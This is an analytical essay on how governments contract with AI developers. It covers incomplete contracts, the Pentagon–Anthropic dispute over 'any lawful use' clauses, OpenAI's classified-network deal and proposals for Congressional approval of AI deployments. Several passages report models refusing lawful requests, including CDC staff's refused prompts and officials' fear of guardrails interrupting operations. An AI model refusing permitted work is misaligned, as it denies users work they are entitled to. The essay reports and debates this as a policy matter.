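# Allocating Risk and Control in Government Partnerships with AI Developers

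## How governments contract with AI developers and why the contracts have gaps

Governments buy and test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and some have begun to discuss owning part of the companies that develop them. These developers train the models and usually run them for their customers. Besides the price, any arrangement between a government and a developer has to settle what officials may use the model for, what happens when the developer changes it, who pays if it causes harm, and how either side can end the relationship. The parties write down some of these terms and leave the rest open, either because nobody thought of them or because the parties could not agree. One party then decides the open terms as the work goes along.

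### Three kinds of partnership

Governments most often buy access to AI models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office presented them as a way to speed up military adoption of AI (CDAO, 2025). Some staff now use the models directly through GenAI.mil, a portal the department built for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal, and ChatGPT and Grok joined at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

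Other staff use a model through a product sold by another company. Palantir is the prime contractor (the firm that holds the main contract and brings in suppliers beneath it) for the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to help choose targets. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until the department and Anthropic had a dispute over usage limits, a developer's restrictions on what its model may be used for. By September 2026 all Maven work had moved to other models, according to an official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that under such an arrangement, a separate commercial agreement between the developer and the prime contractor may govern how soldiers use the model, whatever the developer has agreed with the government.

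Even a direct purchase can involve close collaboration between the government and the developer. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents that the outlet obtained by suing. All four developers agreed to comment on the department's AI strategy and to run exercises forecasting the risks of future models, and the department could in return brief them on missions and threats. The contracts' stated reason for the forecasting is that developers know what is coming and can help the military avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest. Both points seem right, and both arise because the developer knows things that the buyer needs.

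A government can make a testing agreement with a developer without buying anything. Evaluation institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are public bodies that test frontier models. Though no law required it, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the institute's US counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release.

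Governments can also support a developer financially through grants, share purchases or loan guarantees, which are promises to repay lenders if the company cannot. In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing a proposal for the US government to take a 5% stake in the company. *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) connects the proposal to political pressure over model risks and over whether the public should share in the industry's profits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other leading AI companies to give the government the same share, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A state that accepted such a stake would be shareholder, customer and examiner of the same company. These roles conflict because the state would benefit as a shareholder when it overpaid as a customer.

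### One department and one retrained model

Suppose a pensions department signs a two-year contract for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, to summarise letters from people claiming disability pensions. The contract fixes the price, the hours of service, the security rules and where data may be stored. In the eighth month the developer retrains the model. The new version writes more clearly and makes fewer mistakes with dates, but it more often leaves out the medical details that a claim depends on, and the developer has not broken any term of the contract.

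This is an incomplete contract, meaning it does not specify what happens in every situation. The economist Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize for work on such contracts, illustrates the idea with a coal mine and a power plant in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2016). The plant's owner builds it next to the mine and signs a long-term contract for pure coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine's owner may be entitled to supply it. That is because the mine's owner holds the residual control rights, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and his co-author Sanford Grossman essentially defined ownership as that right.

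In the pensions case, the developer owns the model and runs the servers, so it chooses the version. The department could ask it to keep the old version running, but the staff have by now reorganised their work around the service, so the developer can demand a high price. This is hold-up, in which one side uses the other's dependence to extract better terms after the other has committed itself. Hart adds that a buyer who foresees this may refuse to become dependent even where dependence would be efficient, so the risk of hold-up can prevent useful deals. Governments can also do this to developers. A company that has built a secure installation and hired security-cleared engineers for one ministry has few other customers for either, which lets the ministry press for better terms.

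The department might have asked the developer to refund the cost of reopening badly decided claims. Such a term is a form of risk transfer, meaning that the contract shifts possible losses from the government to the private partner. An indemnity goes further by promising to cover the other party's liability to third parties, here the claimants. Contracts often cap such promises. In autumn 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, issued a standard clause for AI purchases. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the value of the affected order, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). On a $10 million order, the cap is $2.5 million, and the agency pays any costs above that.

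The last factor is the exit option, a party's practical ability to end the partnership without excessive expense or disruption. The pensions department may have a valid right to cancel, but its ability to use that right depends on whether it has tried a second model on its own letters and kept its own records of what good summaries look like. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that relying solely on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

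| What the pensions contract leaves open | Who decides or pays by default |
|---|---|
| Which version runs, and when an old one retires | The developer, which controls the servers |
| Which requests the model refuses | The developer, through training and filters |
| Whether the new version is good enough | The department, judging only by outputs |
| Who pays for retesting and lost time | The department |
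| Whether staff may put the model to a new use | The department in the first instance, unless the developer blocks it |
| Who answers to a claimant wrongly turned down | The department, under law outside the contract |

A standard clause can change some of these defaults. GSA's clause requires the contractor to report within seven calendar days any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the output worse or less truthful. It also lets the government suspend use at any time. Where the clause conflicts with the contractor's terms of service, the clause prevails, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Under such a clause, the pensions department would have learned of the retraining from the developer rather than from an angry claimant, but notice and the right to suspend use would not have restored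 the old version.

### Why contracts for models are unusually incomplete

Nobody specifies a frontier model's behaviour the way an engineer specifies a bridge, with requirements that the finished product can be measured against. The developer trains the model on enormous amounts of text and on feedback, then tries it to find out what it does. Tests before purchase cover only a sample of cases, and within weeks the staff will send the model letters unlike any in the sample. Much of what the department cares about is also non-contractible quality, which both parties can see but no court can verify. GSA's drafters evidently ran into this problem. Their clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, and it reserves the government's right to assess the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of the government's choosing. Neither term sets a result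 that a court could measure.

The product also changes faster than the contract. Michael argued for using several models because "every month this industry changes", so any single supplier may fall behind. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), a synthesis that relies on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that much recent progress has come from work after the main training run and from using more computation when the model answers. A developer can therefore change a model substantially while selling it under the same name. Progress is also uneven, and strong systems fail at tasks that look easy, so a version that improves on average can still get worse at the job a department bought it for.

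Agencies also find uses for AI that nobody had in mind when the contract was signed. The Intercept found that later versions of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements list additional deliverables, though the government blacked out the descriptions. By early 2026 the department wanted the same companies' models on its classified networks. One official said of GenAI.mil, "I'll use it for anything I can". Most staff probably treat a general-purpose tool this way, which quickly makes a list of approved uses outdated.

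Finally, only the developer sees the model's parameters, training data and internal test results, while the government has information about how the model is used that the developer may lack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran. Neither party alone has all the facts needed to apply a usage limit that depends on both how the model works and what soldiers did with it.

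Some of this is true of ordinary cloud software, which companies have long updated without asking their customers, but the problem is much greater with AI models. A software supplier can normally say which function changed and what it now does, while a developer that retrains a model can report test scores and known problems but cannot list every change in behaviour. Haste also creates gaps. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their February 2026 agreement on classified networks in a few days, and Altman was announcing amendments by 2 March.

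### What the law supplies when the contract runs out

In the United States, the government's powers over a contractor depend largely on the type of agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for buying, provides standard clauses for many points that the parties have not negotiated. Several of these give the government powers that a private customer would not have. Termination for convenience lets it end a contract even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. It must pay for work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the contractor expected on the remainder. In many contracts, it can also order changes without the contractor's consent and settle the price afterwards. The usual terms for commercial products and services, which cover most off-the-shelf software, keep termination for convenience but have long required both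 sides to agree to changes in writing. An agency that buys a model as a commercial service may therefore find it easier to end the contract than to make the developer change what it provides.

Disputes under FAR contracts follow the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. The contractor takes its claim to the contracting officer, the official who runs the contract for the agency, and can then appeal to a specialised board or to the Court of Federal Claims. In the meantime it usually has to keep performing. Tillipman describes enforcement under these rules as "primarily reactive, not preventive". Suppose the pensions department were American and began using the model to decide pension claims, not just summarise them, and the developer believed the contract did not allow this. The developer would file a claim and go on serving the model. It might win money a year or two later, long after the decisions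 had gone out.

Other transaction agreements (OTs) are not governed by the FAR, and the parties negotiate most of their terms. The Decoder reported that the four awards of July 2025 took this form. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to OTs, so a duty to keep working during a dispute, a right to terminate or a procedure for appeals exists only if the agreement includes it. A developer's protections can therefore depend on how well it bargains and on the exact text, which outsiders rarely see. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's agreement that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both called it a draft, and OpenAI said it had rejected the language. However, a government lawyer had first confirmed the document as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

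Procurement rules are also changing. Since 1 February 2026, defence contracting officers have used a rewritten chapter on information technology, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*. Formal changes to the FAR have started too, and Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* lists terminations among the subjects of the first four proposed rules. GSA's clause is a deviation from the agency's regulations and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or takes it through formal rulemaking.

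Default rules in Europe differ from the American ones. With narrow exceptions, a British department can end or alter a contract only where the contract gives it that right, although the government's standard terms often allow termination without cause. Disputes go to the ordinary courts. French law is closer to the American position, since a public authority may change or end a contract in the public interest but owes compensation. The EU's 2014 procurement directive and the UK's Procurement Act 2023 restrict changes even when both sides agree to them. A substantial change, such as one that greatly widens the contract's scope or shifts its terms in the supplier's favour, generally requires a new competition unless an exception applies. Outside defence, a British or French ministry therefore has less room than the Pentagon had to sign a contract first and add uses later.

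When a situation falls outside the written terms, three questions remain in any country and type of agreement: who pays if the model fails or hurts someone, who decides what happens with an unplanned new version or use, and who can leave in practice. The answers affect one another. A department that can switch suppliers in a month hardly needs a say over retraining, and a developer that must pay for every harm will want control over every use.

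## Who decides how a model may be used: the government's view and the developers' view

The pensions department's contract did not say whether staff could put the model to new uses. A government can settle that question in advance with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use the model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's own policy. The developer can instead write usage limits into the contract or build them into the software. In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon demanded the clause from Anthropic, which kept two limits, refusing to supply Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, so the dispute was almost entirely about who decides how the model may be used.

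### The "any lawful use" policy

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set the policy in a memo of 9 January 2026 on AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that sentence as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model trained to refuse lawful requests limits the military much as a written ban does. Hegseth also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and judged moving too slowly to be riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what people want.

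GSA tried to bring the same rule to civilian agencies. Its draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but the vendor would not have to retrain the model to comply. That exception would have been hard to apply because many refusals come from training. A vendor could have switched off its filters, met its obligations and still delivered a model that refused lawful requests.

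After industry objected, GSA published a narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only features the vendor already sold commercially. Under that wording, an agency has to negotiate for any new use. According to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026), the clause GSA issued in the autumn included some of the changes industry had asked for and took effect on 19 October. The civilian government has therefore moved some way back from the position the Pentagon still holds.

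### The government's case

Officials base their case on accountability. If a strike kills the wrong people, Congress can question the defence secretary and voters can remove the president, but neither has much power over the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official argued in February that the military had issued only lawful orders and was itself responsible for using Anthropic's tools legally. That argument leaves open who would compensate people harmed by a use the developer had opposed. On this view, a company that sells the air force a language model should have no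 say over how it is used, just as a company that sells it a missile has no say over the targets.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, told Pirate Wires that as the two sides worked through hypotheticals, Anthropic kept insisting that it should judge cases outside its terms. Michael replied that he could not predict every exception a department of three million people would need. Any list of limits will eventually fail to cover some case. Economists call the right to decide such cases residual control rights, and Michael did not want the supplier to hold them. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer with minutes to act cannot wait for such a call. Michael told DefenseScoop that the department needed guardrails tuned for military work,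 but would not let suppliers set the rules.

Officials also fear that a model will fail them during combat. Michael told Fortune (2026) in March that he had pictured a guardrail or refusal interrupting the next operation and leaving people at risk, and that he took this worry to Hegseth. The America First Policy Institute argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical tool creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. A federal appeals court accepted the concern in September when it upheld one of the government's measures against Anthropic.

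The strength of this last argument depends on how the model reaches the user. The best evidence on this is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic handed its government model over to the department or to a prime contractor. After that, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its two limits were written terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic therefore could not have stopped a mission by switching the model off.

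A model could still refuse requests because of its training. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of their prompts, though they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a new model before delivering it. The court noted that this concern would have remained even if Anthropic had signed an "any lawful use" clause. It applies equally to every other developer. The department also tests each new model before approving it.

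The argument from accountability is stronger, but officials took it a little too far. It establishes who should decide how the armed forces fight, but not that a company must sell them a particular service, and Amodei accepted from the start that the department could pick another supplier. Refusing to sell amounts to a veto only when the buyer has no other supplier. Although Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, Claude had been the only model cleared for classified work until shortly before then, so the complaint about a veto had some merit at the time. It has become weaker as other models have replaced Claude.

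### The developers' case

Anthropic first argued that its proposed limits came from understanding how its particular models behave, including their edge cases and failure modes. Amodei told Michael this in an email of 15 January, adding that the limits were not an attempt to second-guess the department on its operations. Publicly, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving the models' reliability, and that the department had not accepted.

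The developer usually knows more about where its model fails, so this argument for developer control deserves to be taken seriously. That knowledge gives the developer a reason to warn the buyer, but it does not by itself show that the developer should decide. An aircraft manufacturer publishes the speed above which the wings may fail, but a pilot under fire may choose to exceed it. Amodei would presumably reply that the people endangered include civilians who never agreed to the risk. The argument for developer control also weakens as models improve, as Amodei concedes.

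Amodei's objection to surveillance was mainly about the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and in the past nobody had the staff to assemble them all. A capable model could automatically combine them into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. Requiring use to be lawful is therefore a weak safeguard, because legislators wrote the law when this was impractical. In his emails, Amodei also raised the technical concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but most of his objection rests on a political judgement that anyone could make. A developer has no special standing to make that judgement for the country, but it doesn't need any to decline to take part. Tillipman would rather leave such questions to Congress and the courts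 than to either party to a contract.

The third argument is about who interprets the law. If the department alone decides what the law permits, a contract that allows all lawful uses allows any use the department believes is lawful. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said on 26 February that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons and wanted only "all lawful purposes", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic said that the department's latest contract wording had nevertheless made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could fairly ask why the department objected to limits on things it would never do, and the department could fairly ask why Anthropic gave up so much to keep limits that would never apply. Anthropic could answer that an assurance would not bind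 a later secretary, and the department could answer that every other supplier would soon demand limits of its own.

Anthropic also insisted that it wanted no part in operations. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, it said that its two exceptions had not, as far as it knew, affected any government mission. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei described them as limits on broad areas of use that had nothing to do with operational decisions. This account fits badly with the telephone call that Michael described. A flat ban requires no further decisions from the company once the contract is signed, but it can give the wrong result in a case nobody foresaw. Allowing exceptions to the ban fixes that but makes the company a decision-maker during operations, which is what the department feared. Better drafting would not have removed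 this difficulty, because the contract could not cover every case in advance.

OpenAI, Google and xAI, unlike Anthropic, had all accepted "lawful" use by 24 February, according to Michigan Public (2026). But hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

### From the July 2025 agreement to the designation

Anthropic's other transaction agreement (OT) of July 2025 was worth up to $200 million and was to run for two years. Anthropic's terms for defence work already ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and nobody in the department treated these limits as a danger. The same limits were in force when the department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

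The dispute began in the autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions, and by January its terms for defence customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It kept the two limits. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from 4 December until 4 March, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these exchanges as respectful throughout.

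Two events in January soured the talks. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Anthropic denied having expressed any concern, and Amodei told the department that he did not object to the use. Michael later listed the episode among his reasons for distrusting the company. The second event was Hegseth's memo, which ordered department officials to adopt what had been a bargaining position. Both sides then argued in public. Amodei published a long essay that called for hard limits on the abuse of AI within democracies, and Hegseth said that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

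Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier from government work. The act lets the president compel companies to supply goods and services for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

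On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Michael wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on the 3rd, and Anthropic received its letter on the 4th. The letter was much narrower than the announcement and covered only products in national security systems. On the morning of the 4th, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying the two sides were "very close".

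If the department had only wanted a different product, it could have ended the agreement and bought one, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. Instead, Hegseth's announcement put at risk Anthropic's sales to companies uninvolved in the dispute, while his under secretary was still trying to close the deal. Whatever the merits of "any lawful use", this was pressure from outside the contract to change its terms. Courts have since disagreed over whether it was legal. The civilian side of government, at least, has resumed buying. GSA suspended Claude on its AI platform on the day of Trump's order, and in late October it was offering agencies 40% off Claude usage, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

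### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks hours after Hegseth's post. The company said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's. The main clauses, which appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), start from the department's position that it may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and each limit refers to existing law or policy.

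Under OpenAI's weapons clause, its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy is a Pentagon directive of January 2023, which does not ban autonomous weapons but requires testing and designs that leave commanders and operators appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Where the directive does not call for human control, the clause forbids nothing, and the department wrote the directive. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise applies only to decisions that already need a human's approval. Anthropic's ban had no such condition.

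In response to the worry that the department could rewrite its rules, OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording, however, gives a version date only for the weapons directive. The years after the names of the surveillance statutes are the years Congress passed them, and the other references are to "applicable" law and directives. If the contract also fixes the versions of those laws and directives, it must do so in another clause.

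On surveillance, the first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with the Fourth Amendment and a list of intelligence laws. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority for mass domestic surveillance anyway. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* replies that governments have stretched what counts as technically legal to cover sweeping programmes before. The critics had the stronger argument, because the clause added little to the law if Mulligan was right, and would have let the department use purchased data if Amodei was right about it.

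The reaction was bad enough that Altman conceded the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). On 2 March OpenAI published two further sentences. The first bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. In the second, the department understands this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal information bought commercially. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

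The sentence on bought data is a real gain because it addresses the example Amodei had used to show the law lagging behind, and it goes beyond what he said the law then required. The weak point is the word "intentionally". If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts, the answer might include forty Americans with their addresses and habits, even though the analyst did not set out to monitor them. Tillipman argues that this qualifier may negate the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products. She also notes that the new sentence opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which refers back to authorities that the Pentagon interprets.

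### Who can stop a use while it is happening

OpenAI relied more on engineering than on contract wording. The department can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field such as drones. OpenAI runs and can update its own safety software around the model, including classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag or block forbidden requests. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the users. OpenAI says these measures let it check for itself that nobody crosses its limits.

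| Limit | Who interprets it in the first instance | Who can stop a breach as it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans | The department's users, though the ban does not depend on what the law allows | Nobody outside the department |
| Anthropic: no fully autonomous weapons | The same | Nobody outside the department |
| OpenAI: no intentional domestic surveillance | The department, by reference to surveillance law | OpenAI, if its classifiers recognise the use |
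| OpenAI: no directing of autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | The department, which writes some of the rules | OpenAI, by keeping models off field devices and through its classifiers |
| OpenAI: no high-stakes decisions that need human approval | The department | OpenAI, if its classifiers recognise the use |
| OpenAI: no use by defence intelligence agencies without a new agreement | Either side, since the test is simply who the user is | OpenAI, through its control of access |

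Anthropic had stricter contract terms but no way to enforce them, while OpenAI accepted looser terms and kept some technical control. The government's preference for OpenAI's arrangement is odd, given what it said about models failing mid-operation. A classifier that OpenAI runs and updates could block a request during a battle, and nothing in Anthropic's arrangement could. Tillipman suggests that the department accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a model being disabled mid-operation. That explanation fits the contract terms, which leave interpretation to the department, but not the classifiers, unless officials expected them not to block requests at critical moments.

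The published terms give OpenAI full discretion over its safety software but let the department use its models for any lawful purpose, and Tillipman asks which term prevails when the software blocks a lawful use. Hegseth's memo suggests that the department would prevail, as does a disputed draft calling for "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected. Altman told staff that they did not get to make operational decisions, and said he hoped the models would be good enough for the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That hope depends on bargaining power that OpenAI will have only as long as its models are clearly better than the alternatives.

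OpenAI's safeguards have limits even if nobody tries to weaken them. A classifier can screen a request but seldom has information about its purpose. It should catch an order to profile a named American, but it will struggle when an analyst asks the model to match two lists of phone identifiers, because nothing in the lists shows whose phones they are. Keeping models off drones makes an autonomous weapon harder to build, but a drone with a data link could still receive instructions from a model in the cloud. The remedy OpenAI names for a breach is to end the contract, but if it discovered the breach afterwards, the surveillance or strike would already have taken place.

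OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer, but it is doubtful that many will want them. Google and xAI had accepted lawful use before OpenAI's deal existed, and Altman told staff that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government that it would do whatever it wanted. Hegseth's 180-day deadline had passed by the time ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August, so the contracts behind all three should now contain the clause. Because the department already has three suppliers on the platform, a developer that asks for more limits than they did will get them only if its model does something that the other three cannot.

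## The view that statutes or a different kind of contract should do the work

The Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about terms, but all three expected a contract to settle how the armed forces may use AI. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this "regulation by contract". She thinks it is the wrong way to govern surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence work, and wants Congress and the courts to decide those questions. Other scholars would leave more to contracts, but think the two sides should write down how they will make decisions together instead of trying to predict what will happen.

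### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance never applied to Google or xAI, so the department could avoid the ban by switching suppliers. An act of Congress would bind the department whichever model it used.

Legislators also debate bills in public, and they need another vote to change a law. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms within days, under pressure that included a user boycott. The public learned of the new wording from an internal memo that Altman posted on X. The two sides could weaken the terms just as quickly, and if they did so in a classified contract, outsiders might never know.

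Tillipman's last objection is that enforcement comes too late. Ending an agreement cannot undo a forbidden use, and it withdraws the whole product. In wartime, ending the agreement may not even work. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The administration is also cutting back the general procurement rules, which leaves more to be settled in each negotiation.

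Her contrast between contracts and statutes is a little too sharp. GSA published its AI clause in draft and narrowed it after industry objected, so officials can make procurement rules in public and apply them to many vendors at once. Statutes can also fail to stop a secret programme in time. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was unlawful, nine years after a secret court first approved it under an existing statute. A new law would need some check that operates before a use of AI begins.

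### Approval before deployment

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress list "Protected Use Cases" and ban AI in them by default. The list might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. To use a system for one of these purposes, the president would send Congress a plan describing the model, its safeguards, its test results, who may operate it and which later changes the agency may make. Congress could amend the plan, then approve that one system by ordinary legislation. Narrow AI tools, and testing and development, would have standing approval. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

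The argument starts from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate can't vet every employee, but employees are a check on a president, because they can refuse an illegal order and have reason to fear prosecution if they obey it. The threat of prosecution would not deter an AI system built to be obedient. If a few systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter as much as the choice of the department's head.

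The proposal also accounts for the fact that laws, like contracts, cannot cover everything. Its default ban in effect gives Congress the residual control rights, since anything Congress has not approved stays forbidden. It is also easier to judge one system after seeing its test results than to write rules for every system in advance.

Retraining is a harder problem. Congress could allow maintenance and security fixes without a fresh vote, as the institute suggests, but the update that made the pensions department's model drop medical details would have looked like maintenance too. If every new version needed a vote, agencies would run old models for years. The proposal also asks a lot of Congress, and the institute concedes that gridlock is a reasonable worry. The institute proposes giving Congress its own AI research office, with staff for each party, but doubts that this alone would wake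 Congress from its "current slumber".

### What Congress has in front of it

The most developed text on military use is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy, which the committee finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, a phrase that the Pentagon's own directive already uses without clearly defining it. The draft adds some substance by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and could never let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

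These duties would apply whichever developer supplied the model, and the department could not drop them by changing its own directive. But the draft also directs the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and for testing it relies on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. It is less specific than rival Democratic bills on domestic surveillance, where Amodei thought the law was most out of date. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also found important gaps in senators' proposals for protecting civilians. The bill was still in dispute on 12 November, when Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

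Amodei's outline, published on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), addresses a different problem. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, submit the model to mandatory outside tests, and admit embedded evaluators. A much more capable model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed, and further rules would moderate the pace of the whole industry. The government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". After the events of February, Anthropic has obvious reasons to want such a process.

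None of the five principles limits what the government may do with a model once it has one. If they had been law in January 2026, the Pentagon could still have demanded "any lawful use", and Anthropic would still have had to refuse or comply. Passing everything Amodei asks for would therefore not resolve Tillipman's complaint.

### Slowness, outdated rules and capture

An obvious objection to all these proposals is that Congress moves slowly. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing AI development. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but a bill would still have to survive a presidential veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this constraint because it favours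 light-touch rules. Anyone who wants limits on military AI next year will probably have to get them from contracts or the defence bill.

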